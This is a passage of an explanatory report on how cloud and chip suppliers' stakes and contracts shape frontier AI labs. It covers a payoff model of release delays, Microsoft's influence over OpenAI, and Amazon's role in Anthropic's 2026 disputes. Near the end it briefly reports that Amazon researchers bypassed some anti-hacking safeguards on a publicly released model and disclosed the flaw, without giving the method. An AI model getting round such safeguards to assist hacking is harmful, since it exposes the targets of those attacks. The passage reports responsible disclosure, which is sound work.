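### Three parts of a supplier's payoff

A simple model can show how a delay affects a supplier. Write the supplier's payoff as

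P = M + αV + R,

where M is its profit from selling compute to the lab, α is its share of the lab, V is the lab's value, and R is its profit from its own rival models. A lab that holds back a finished model for more safety testing can change all three, and only sometimes in an obvious direction.

**Profit on compute.** Because of the minimum payments, M depends on the larger of the lab's use and its minimum commitment. Suppose Anthropic planned to buy $13 billion of capacity from Amazon in a year, against a minimum of $11 billion, and a delay cut its needs to $10 billion. Amazon would still receive the $11 billion minimum, so its revenue would fall by $2 billion. At an assumed profit margin of 30%, it would lose $0.6 billion in profit.

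Amazon might avoid even that loss by renting the spare capacity to someone else. It might have made more money that way in the third quarter of 2026, when short-term compute was scarce and expensive. By the end of November, SpaceX was cutting its rents, and a supplier left with spare chips would have lost more. The lab might also use more compute during a delay, for example to retrain the model. This term could therefore be a gain or a loss, although its size is limited while the minimums last. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds that the lab pays only as the supplier delivers capacity, so a late data centre postpones the supplier's revenue but a late model does not.

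**Share of the lab's value.** A delay usually lowers V because the lab loses sales and may permanently lose customers. But V can rise if the extra testing prevents a disaster. In the earlier example, a six-month delay cost Anthropic about $16 billion in sales, or 1.5% of its value at the listing. If a serious accident would destroy a third of that value, the delay would have to cut the chance of one by more than about 4.4 percentage points to benefit shareholders. If Anthropic's value instead fell by 5% because investors feared a lasting loss of customers, the delay would have to cut the chance by more than 15 points.

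This calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company unless Anthropic has to pay for it through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. A release could therefore benefit shareholders, whether or not they are suppliers, while harming the world.

**Profit on rival models** (R) rises if customers move from the delayed model to the supplier's own. It could fall if news that Claude had shown a dangerous ability led governments to restrict similar models, including the supplier's. R is zero for suppliers without their own models, such as Micron.

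### Amazon's position

Amazon's Anthropic shares were worth about $161 billion at the listing, so a 1% fall in Anthropic's value costs Amazon about $1.6 billion. Amazon's compute contract with Anthropic brings in an average of at least $11 billion a year. At a 30% margin, that is at least $3.3 billion in annual profit, or about what Amazon would lose if Anthropic's value fell by 2%. At a 40% margin, the equivalent fall would be 2.7%.

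If Amazon converted its notes into shares, it would lose about $2.9 billion for each 1% fall in Anthropic's value, so a 1.1% fall would cancel out a year of profit from compute. The $110 billion contract would yield $33 billion of profit over its full ten years, about as much as Amazon would lose on its present shares if Anthropic's value fell by 20%.

Ordinary movements in Anthropic's share price are large compared with the assumed compute profit. Zinner reports that Anthropic closed at $88.91 on 20 November, its second day of trading. The rise from $83 added about $11.5 billion to the value of Amazon's stake, as much as three and a half years of that profit. Changes in Anthropic's value also affect Amazon's results. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's private investments, chiefly Anthropic, produced gains of $62.9 billion between January and September 2026.

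If a six-month delay lowered Anthropic's value by 5%, Amazon would lose about $8 billion on its shares and perhaps $0.6 billion of compute profit. It would also lose fees on Claude sales through its cloud. If 40% of the $16 billion in lost sales would have gone through cloud marketplaces, and the clouds kept a third of that, they would lose about $2.1 billion in fees. Amazon's share might be half, or $1.1 billion. Some customers would probably buy another model on the same marketplace, so the actual fee loss would be smaller.

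Amazon would therefore lose a little under $10 billion, more than four-fifths of it through its shares. It would want Anthropic to release the model for much the same reason as any other large shareholder. If investors expected Anthropic to lose nothing beyond the $16 billion in sales, Amazon would lose only about $2.3 billion through its shares, and its interests as a seller would matter nearly as much.

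### Google and the rival model

Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so the same 5% fall would cost it $7.4 billion. Its compute contract is worth more per year than Amazon's. At a 30% margin, Google would make about $5 billion a year in profit from it, or 3.4% of the value of its stake. But Google also sells Gemini, which could gain from a delay to Claude.

As a rule of thumb from the model, ignoring compute, a supplier with a rival AI model gains from a lab's loss if its AI model captures a larger share of the lost value than the supplier owns of the lab. Google would need to capture more than about 13 cents of every dollar the lab lost. If Google also lost $1.5 billion on compute and resale fees, the threshold would rise to about 16 cents.

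Gemini is one of the few close substitutes for Claude, so it could plausibly capture that much. If it captured 30% of the $55 billion that Anthropic lost, Google would gain $16.5 billion from Gemini and come out about $7.6 billion ahead. Google would then have no reason to rush Anthropic. The main worry would be that Google might welcome Anthropic's difficulties or add to them by delivering extra capacity slowly.

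Google's stake makes that less attractive because, in this example, it offsets $7.4 billion of the $16.5 billion gain, or about 45%. SpaceX, by contrast, has rival models but no known stake in Anthropic, so it would keep everything those models gained from a setback at Anthropic. Its main reason to keep supplying Anthropic is the rent. In June, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported rent of $1.25 billion a month, which was due to more than double by December.

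Clayton and Jorgensen's model makes conflicting predictions for Google. It predicts that a company will want to own shares in the maker of a complement and bet against the maker of a substitute. Anthropic's Claude is a complement to Google's chips and a substitute for Gemini. Google bought shares in Anthropic, which suggests either that Anthropic matters more to it as a chip customer than as a competitor, or that it wanted a hedge in case Claude beat Gemini.

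Lichtenberg compares Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares with Microsoft's 1997 investment in its rival Apple. Microsoft's Windows operating system competed with Apple's Mac, but Microsoft also sold its Office programs to Mac users.

The model treats each supplier as a single decision-maker, but large companies don't always act as one. At Google, the managers who allocate chips, develop Gemini and oversee the Anthropic shares may have different targets. Hunold and Schlütter mention an estimate from American television that one division of a merged company valued each dollar of another division's profit at only 79 cents. A Google manager deciding who gets scarce chips might give Anthropic's share price much less weight than that, in which case the stake would protect Anthropic less than the arithmetic implies.

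### Broadcom as a lender

Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock at the listing, so a 1% fall in Anthropic's value costs it only about $10 million. It has also offered to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. At 9%, interest on the full amount would come to about $3.8 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom has also guaranteed $29 billion of debt in a separate vehicle, which bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic.

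A lender has different interests from a shareholder. If Anthropic tripled in value, Broadcom's Anthropic shares would gain about $2 billion, but its loans would still earn only the agreed interest. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom might lose much of what it had lent. If it recovered half, each percentage point added to the chance of failure would raise its expected loss on the full $42 billion by about $210 million, as much as a 21% fall in the value of its shares would cost it.

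A lender gains little from an unusually successful release but could lose heavily if the release led to a ruinous accident. As long as Anthropic has plenty of cash, a six-month delay barely affects its ability to repay, so Broadcom should be fairly relaxed about one and might even prefer caution. If Anthropic ran short of money and needed sales from the next model to pay its rent, Broadcom would want the model released quickly, and it would have stronger contractual rights than any other supplier.

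Broadcom also relies heavily on Anthropic's orders. It would probably object more to Anthropic ordering fewer chips than to a late model release.

### Suppliers that own parts of several labs

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all hold shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. When one lab loses customers to the other, these suppliers recover part of their loss through their stake in the other lab. Suppose a delay costs Anthropic $10 billion of its value, of which $3 billion goes to OpenAI and $3 billion to Gemini. The table compares this case with a similar setback at OpenAI and with a joint slowdown in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini each lose $10 billion.

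| Shareholder | Share of Anthropic | Share of OpenAI | Anthropic delays alone | OpenAI delays alone | All three slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | about 5% | −$1.3bn | −$0.1bn | −$2.0bn |
| Google | 13.4% | none known | +$1.7bn | +$3.4bn | −$11.3bn |
| Microsoft | 0.1% | about 23% | +$0.7bn | −$2.3bn | −$2.3bn |
| Nvidia | 0.9% | about 3.5% | about 0 | −$0.3bn | −$0.4bn |
| Fund with 1% of each lab and of Gemini | 1% | 1% | −$0.04bn | −$0.04bn | −$0.3bn |

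The figures leave out compute sales, Amazon's own models and the suppliers' stakes in smaller labs. For Microsoft and Nvidia, they count only the Anthropic shares bought at the listing, and they assume Nvidia's share of OpenAI has not changed since the early 2026 round. The $3 billion transfers are also assumptions. If customers mostly left Claude for a lab in which none of these companies had a stake, Microsoft and Google would gain much less.

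If Anthropic runs into trouble, Amazon's OpenAI shares recover only about a tenth of its loss in this example. Amazon is nearly indifferent when OpenAI alone delays, because its much larger share of Anthropic's gain offsets its loss on OpenAI. Microsoft, by contrast, has a strong financial interest in how quickly OpenAI releases its models, and would do slightly better if Anthropic released its own more slowly.

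Every shareholder in the table loses when all the labs slow down, since customers cannot switch to a lab that hasn't slowed. Suppliers would probably lose compute sales too. When one lab cuts back, a cloud company can hope to rent the chips to a competitor, but in a general slowdown the competitors would be cutting back as well. A supplier that does not object to one lab's delay might therefore oppose a law or agreement that delayed all of them. The exception would be a slowdown that prevented an accident serious enough to damage the whole industry.

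### Comparison with an ordinary investor

Any Anthropic shareholder loses money when a delayed release lowers the share price. A pension fund with a stake as large as Amazon's would lose the same $8 billion in the six-month example, and unlike Amazon, it could have votes. The desire for a quick release therefore comes mostly from owning shares, and replacing Amazon with an ordinary investor wouldn't remove it.

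Without the shares, the model contains only M, the profit on compute, and R, the profit on rival models. An ordinary investor in Anthropic has neither. A fund that also owns shares in Alphabet and Amazon has a small indirect interest in both, which is why researchers worry about common ownership too, but it has no chips to withhold or funding to defer.

The difference is clearest when a lab decides how much compute to buy. Suppose that Anthropic spends an extra $1 billion on Amazon's chips and gets only $900 million of value from them. An ordinary investor with Amazon's current stake of 14.6% would lose $14.6 million. Amazon would lose the same amount on its shares, but at a 30% margin it would make $300 million on the chips if it could not have rented them to anyone else. Amazon would still profit if Anthropic got no value from the chips, because its share of the loss would be $146 million.

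Competition between labs can produce the same conflict on a larger scale. If Anthropic and OpenAI each spent an extra $10 billion on compute to overtake the other and ended up with the same customers, a fund with 5% of both would lose $1 billion. If Amazon sold them the extra compute, it would lose about $2 billion on its shares but make a $6 billion profit on the sales. Amazon would therefore gain from a race that the fund would want to stop.

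Supplier influence is therefore more likely to show in the size of a lab's compute commitments, which can make a later delay hard to afford, than in its release dates.

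## Microsoft's influence on OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft has been OpenAI's supplier and part-owner since 2019, and its stake has the longest public record of any supplier's stake in a frontier lab. The two companies have disagreed often enough to give some idea of how much influence the stake gave Microsoft.

To judge whether Microsoft influenced an OpenAI decision, it helps to ask what each company wanted beforehand, what Microsoft did, what OpenAI did next, and whether something else explains the result. OpenAI could have made a decision that pleased Microsoft for its own reasons. In January 2023, for example, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask when ChatGPT would have a paid subscription. Altman asked if he had a preference, and Nadella replied that sooner was best, according to messages that the technology news site GeekWire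 found in court filings. OpenAI launched the subscription on 1 February. Altman was already hoping to launch around the end of January because ChatGPT had more users than OpenAI's computers could handle, so Nadella's message probably changed very little.

The messages became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival lab. In 2024 he accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission, and Microsoft of helping them. His lawyers picked many of the published documents to support his case, so the published record may make Microsoft look more powerful than the complete files would.

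In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's claim against Microsoft go to trial. Her ruling, available as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, cites notes of an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives that include the words "we are effectively owning", apparently about OpenAI. In May the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict was advisory, and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jurors never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided a breach. Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed all the claims, according to Dechert (2026), the law firm that defended Microsoft, so Microsoft won without any court deciding how much influence it had.

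### The first contracts

Microsoft had little influence over OpenAI at first. It supplied OpenAI with cheap computing from 2016. A year later, its cloud executives refused a request for 10,000 servers because of the cost, and OpenAI took the project to Google. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

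The 2019 deal made Microsoft OpenAI's only cloud supplier, which left OpenAI much less able to seek better terms elsewhere. Microsoft invested $1 billion, for which it could receive up to $20 billion of the new subsidiary's future profits, and agreed to build a supercomputer for OpenAI. According to the ruling on FindLaw, Microsoft also received an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source.

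Microsoft's investment also gave it a veto over some major decisions, although it had no seat on OpenAI's board and no vote in choosing it. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that needed the approval of the subsidiary's limited partners, who invested money but did not run it. The list covered changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Partners voted in proportion to their contributions, and GeekWire reports that Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total.

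Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021, with its profits capped at $12 billion, and $10 billion in January 2023, with a cap of $60 billion. Together with the cap on its earlier investment, these add up to $92 billion, the return that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected to its board that month. A footnote in Smith's memo described a 20% annual increase from 2025, which GeekWire calculated could roughly double the return within four years. OpenAI had presented the profit caps as a way of putting its mission ahead of its investors. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that she was not sure the cap was "terribly constraining", and expected cloud sales to bring in far more than the investment itself.

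In September 2020, when Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes Altman telling him privately that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to compete with Google, and that Microsoft was the way to get the money "with the least compromise". Altman also pointed out that OpenAI could still offer its models to anyone through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to run them.

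The hope of more money from Microsoft also affected what OpenAI worked on. Mira Murati, then a vice president, noted in 2022 that the goal people inside the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman called the target important for getting Microsoft's next investment, and OpenAI expanded its sales team to reach it. Murati heard about Microsoft's demands from Altman, who may have been using them to justify something he wanted anyway. Still, this is some of the best evidence that a supplier's money changed a lab's priorities, and Microsoft didn't need a vote to have this effect.

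### The AGI clause

In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Once OpenAI declared that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), Microsoft would lose access to later models. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

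The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft protected OpenAI's mission by keeping its most powerful future systems from an investor. It also gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft, because OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) described reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

The 2019 definition of AGI left room for disagreement over whether a system met it. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* called a contractual dispute "almost inevitable" because the terms were unclear and a lot of money depended on them.

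A later agreement apparently used a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This would have made the clause much less dangerous for Microsoft. But the test depended on what the systems could earn, so OpenAI could perhaps have declared AGI before anyone received the money.

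### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Former directors testified that they acted because of a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati, then chief technology officer, told Nadella and Scott about the decision only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Although Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion, it could not prevent the decision or prepare for it.

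Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reported from the trial that Nadella mainly feared Altman's team would join Google or start a competing company. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to hire them. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost at about $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and unvested OpenAI equity. That was nearly twice what Microsoft had promised OpenAI. The board did not reinstate Altman, and on Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire him and key members of his team.

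OpenAI's employees had begun to revolt before this offer. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and several researchers resigned on the Friday. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of staff had promised to follow. By Monday, most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft's subsidiary unless the board resigned. More than 700 eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. The employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis endangered that sale. Thrive and other investors wanted Altman back too.

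Altman returned within days. Nadella denied demanding his return, according to People Matters, and testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing". His account is plausible because Microsoft would have had to spend $25 billion to rebuild something it already had access to. The employees would probably have pressed for Altman's return even without Microsoft.

But Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to leave much more credible. Hundreds of people could move together to one employer, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the computers they used. The board could easily imagine OpenAI collapsing while Microsoft carried on with OpenAI's staff. Without the offer, the employees would have had to find separate jobs or raise money for a new lab, and the board could have waited longer.

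Microsoft needed money, computing capacity and the licence to do this, but it did not need shares in OpenAI. The shares gave Microsoft a reason to want OpenAI to survive, and Nadella seems to have treated the subsidiary as a fallback in case OpenAI failed.

### Microsoft and the new directors

As part of negotiating his return, Altman discussed possible new directors with Microsoft's leaders. When he asked on 21 November whether one candidate would be acceptable, Nadella answered "No", and Scott replied "Strong strong no" about a candidate. The names were hidden in the published messages until Nadella testified in May 2026.

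GeekWire reported after the testimony that Scott had objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged that he had opposed both Greene and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Neither joined the board. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Microsoft also proposed 14 candidates and that only one, the former Gates Foundation chief Sue Desmond-Hellmann, became a director. She joined some time after the crisis.

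The first new board consisted of the technology executive Bret Taylor, the economist Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Smith thought Summers was "too risky a proposition". Altman also disliked the arrangement, but he asked Microsoft's leaders whether they would accept it, and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

Musk's lawyers presented these messages as proof that Microsoft had power over a nonprofit in which it had no formal role. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones, according to California Insider. Summers's appointment supports Nadella's account, because a company with a real veto would hardly have let Altman proceed over its president's objection. Microsoft may have been more successful at keeping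 out candidates connected to Google and Amazon, although the messages don't prove that either would otherwise have joined.

None of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem and wanted a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from blowing up. That was what a supplier and investor needed from the board, but a director worried about dangerous models might have looked for other people. Altman was asking Microsoft's leaders, who had an interest in a stable supplier of models, about who would oversee a nonprofit with a much broader purpose.

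### The observer seat

When Altman returned, OpenAI also agreed to let Microsoft send an observer to board meetings. This made it less likely that the board would surprise Microsoft again, as it had on 17 November.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made good progress and an observer was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in Europe and the United States were then examining the partnership, which gave Microsoft another reason to give up a visible sign of influence. Apple had reportedly been about to get a similar seat, but OpenAI decided to have no observers and to hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

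Microsoft probably lost little influence by giving up its board observer seat in July 2024. It still had its contracts, its veto over Major Decisions and a joint safety review with OpenAI, and it could learn a good deal about the lab's plans by supplying its computers. Its most important power was also about to become useful.

### The value of Microsoft's consent

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would end the capped-profit structure and turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI itself had wanted to restructure for several years. In February 2022 Altman had sent Microsoft a plan that aimed to remove the nonprofit "from formal control".

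Microsoft could stop the conversion, however, because a change of structure was a Major Decision. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive responsible for corporate deals, confirmed in a deposition that the approval right covered it. OpenAI also had until the end of 2025 to complete the conversion. SoftBank, which led a funding round, had warned that the round could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI missed that deadline.

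Microsoft and OpenAI had to decide how many shares Microsoft would get in exchange for its capped profit rights. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation helped Microsoft because a capped claim makes up a larger part of a less valuable company. If the profit rights were worth $60 billion, for example, they would equal 34% of OpenAI at a valuation of $177 billion but only 17% at $353 billion.

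In September 2025 the companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which new investment then diluted to about 27%. Even at Goldman Sachs's valuation, well below the $500 billion implied when the deal closed, 32.5% was worth about $115 billion. Payments under Microsoft's old rights were capped at about $110 billion that year, and would have reached the cap only if OpenAI eventually earned enormous profits. The cap would have kept rising, and Microsoft gave up some cloud rights in the same deal, so the comparison doesn't isolate what Microsoft received for its consent. But it suggests that the exchange was generous to Microsoft, and a likely reason is that Microsoft could stop the conversion.

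OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 even after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. OpenAI's board lost its sole power to decide when Microsoft's rights ended, which had been the nonprofit's strongest contractual protection against its biggest investor.

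In the deal, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but Microsoft lost its right of first refusal, the chance to supply new computing capacity before OpenAI could buy it elsewhere. The deal also allowed OpenAI to release some models openly and develop certain products with other companies. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon.

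Nadella testified that the partnership benefited both sides. He said Microsoft took an enormous risk on a lab that nobody else would fund and helped create one of the world's largest nonprofits. Under cross-examination, he acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at that nonprofit before March 2026. Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft had protected its own interests at the expense of OpenAI's mission. Microsoft seems to have used its veto over the conversion to get better terms for a plan that OpenAI wanted, so it is hard to blame Microsoft for the plan itself.

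### How OpenAI ended Microsoft's exclusivity

OpenAI's bargaining position improved as it found other suppliers. Microsoft made its first major concession in January 2025, on the day OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a data centre project. Microsoft (2025) announced that its exclusive right to supply new capacity would become a right of first refusal, and that it had "approved" OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI still needed Microsoft's permission at that point, but by October it could buy computing from anyone.

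| | 2019 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cloud suppliers | Microsoft only | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | any | any |
| Sales of OpenAI's models through its API | no API yet | Azure only, to 2030 | Azure only, until AGI | any cloud, but products ship first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence | one model, exclusive for a year | to 2030 | to 2032, exclusive until AGI | to 2032, not exclusive |
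| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, with an expert panel to verify it | no longer affects the revenue share |

In February 2026, OpenAI announced a $50 billion investment from Amazon and a wider partnership, which put pressure on Microsoft's remaining exclusivity. OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that nothing in the announcements changed their October terms. But Amazon wanted to sell OpenAI's technology, and Microsoft, which still had the exclusive right to offer it through the API, might have been able to sue OpenAI over the Amazon deal.

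In April, Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and agreed that OpenAI could offer all its products on any cloud, according to Microsoft. The news site index.vn reported that this removed the risk of a lawsuit over Amazon. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google Cloud by then, so Microsoft was partly giving formal permission for what was already happening.

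In return, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, and OpenAI must keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030. OpenAI's payments continue whatever progress its technology makes, up to a total that The Information reported as $38 billion, according to GeekWire. Willison reads that wording as the end of the AGI clause, six months after the companies created the expert panel. OpenAI can no longer end the payments by declaring AGI. It filed to go public in June, and making the payments predictable may have been worth more to it than keeping that option.

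Microsoft probably found it easier to give up its exclusivity because it held shares in OpenAI. It owns about 23% of the company, so it gains roughly 23 cents of every dollar that sales through Amazon add to OpenAI's value. A supplier without shares would have received only the new payment terms in exchange.

### What the shares added to the contracts

Most of Microsoft's power over OpenAI came from its contracts. It could have had exclusive cloud rights, a licence and a share of revenue without owning any of OpenAI, although OpenAI might not have granted such broad terms to a supplier that invested nothing. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 bought the shares and these rights together, so any estimate of how much it paid for the shares and how much for the licence would be a guess.

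Microsoft's veto over Major Decisions came from the partnership agreement and depended on how much it had invested. Microsoft had no votes for the board, but OpenAI needed its consent to reorganise. The public knew about this right only in outline, and its practical value was hard to see until OpenAI wanted to restructure. Someone assessing another supplier's stake should therefore look for consent rights in old investment agreements, especially if the lab may need to convert, merge or raise money on a deadline.

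The disputes provide no clear evidence that Microsoft used its position to overrule a safety decision. Its known interventions concerned money, customers and keeping rivals away from OpenAI. They still affected governance. Microsoft's job offers weakened the board that had just dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, and the 2025 negotiations removed the board's power to end Microsoft's rights once AGI was reached.

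The terms Microsoft and OpenAI published in October 2025 give Microsoft no new veto over OpenAI's major decisions. If Microsoft kept no earlier veto, its remaining influence rests mainly on OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services, which also makes Microsoft dependent on OpenAI's ability to pay.

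## Amazon and Anthropic in two disputes of 2026

Two disputes involving Amazon and Anthropic in 2026 were about safety, unlike Microsoft's disputes with OpenAI. Around the end of February, the Pentagon moved to punish Anthropic for refusing to lift two limits on the military use of its models. In June, the US government restricted Anthropic's two newest models after Amazon found a weakness in one of them.

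Amazon had no vote at Anthropic during either dispute, but the brokerage INDmoney valued Amazon's Anthropic securities at $190.4 billion in the summer.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic was the first of the leading labs to work with classified US government information, under a supply deal through Amazon's cloud. The Pentagon later asked its AI suppliers to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for autonomous weapons and for the surveillance of Americans. Defence officials said the exceptions were unnecessary because both uses were already illegal. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, dates the dispute to at least early December 2025, after a tense meeting between Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

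On Friday 27 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American company. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. OpenAI announced the same day that it would do the Pentagon's classified work instead, and said its agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also announced a $50 billion investment from Amazon that day. Amazon was therefore buying a large stake in the lab that replaced Anthropic, though the timing may be a coincidence.

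Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of its annual revenue. The label could do far more damage, because Hegseth said it would require every government contractor to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of its business. Anthropic replied that he had no such authority outside defence contracts. Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so on the broadest reading of Hegseth's statement they might have had to choose between the two customers. The designation that followed in March kept Claude out of the armed forces and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.

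### What the investors did

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth shortly before the designation. Albergotti cites two people briefed on the meeting, who said that Anthropic came up and that Jassy declined to take its side. This account is second-hand and comes from one outlet, Semafor, and Amazon and Anthropic both refused to comment on it. *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) repeats the account but credits it to Semafor, so it isn't a second confirmation.

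Jassy also talked to Amodei about the dispute, according to two of the sources in Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*. Reuters did not report what Jassy told him. The investors who contacted Anthropic's executives generally said that they supported the company and wanted it to find a solution with the Pentagon.

The investors may have had innocent reasons for their public silence. One told Albergotti that speaking up might make the administration angrier, and another said that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. If Amazon received the same request, we cannot infer its views from its lack of public support. But the request would explain Jassy's reported conduct with Hegseth less well, since he could have defended Anthropic in a private meeting without a public quarrel.

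Venture capital firms seem to have done more than Amazon. Lightspeed and Iconiq, two of Anthropic's investors, contacted its executives and discussed possible solutions with other shareholders. Some investors called people they knew in the Trump administration. Their main aim was to prevent a ban that would cover all Pentagon contractors. These firms had no government cloud contracts to protect, which may be why they were more willing to lobby.

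Amazon did support Anthropic indirectly. On 4 March the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI, wrote to Hegseth that it was "concerned" by reports that the Pentagon might use the designation in a procurement dispute. The letter did not name Anthropic or defend its two limits. Every company that sells to the government, including Anthropic's competitors, had reason to object to this use of the designation, so Amazon risked little by belonging to the group.

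### Whether investors changed Anthropic's position

Anthropic kept both limits. Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's request, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. On 27 August a federal court in northern California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to a timeline by AllMind. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon claimed in June to have already moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models.

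Anthropic had about 270 investors, and they did not agree on what to ask for. Some wanted Amodei to behave differently. One person told Reuters that the dispute was "an ego and diplomacy problem". J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds, an investment firm with a stake, told Mathews that he respected Anthropic's limits but thought the company had to be realistic about America's adversaries. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company. Others backed it, including Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital, who expected the dispute to help Anthropic and said Amodei had done the right thing whether or not it did.

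Holding firm also did Anthropic less harm than it appeared to. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and some investors thought Amodei could not give in without alienating employees and customers who admired his stance. A shareholder who cared only about money could reasonably have told him to keep the limits and apologise for his tone. The dispute is therefore good evidence that investors could not make Anthropic abandon a safety position that its staff and customers supported, but weaker evidence about whether they could make it abandon one that few customers would notice and that would cost it much of its revenue to keep.

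There is no sign that Amazon influenced Anthropic's decision. If Amazon affected the outcome, it did so by not using its standing with Hegseth on Anthropic's behalf. Nobody can know whether a stronger defence from Jassy would have prevented the designation.

### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had much stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers soon found a way around some of the safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking.

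Herrera and Nolan (2026) interviewed more than half a dozen people for *The week that changed AI*, the fullest account of what followed. They write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call that had been arranged earlier to discuss another subject. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's most advanced models, not just Anthropic's.

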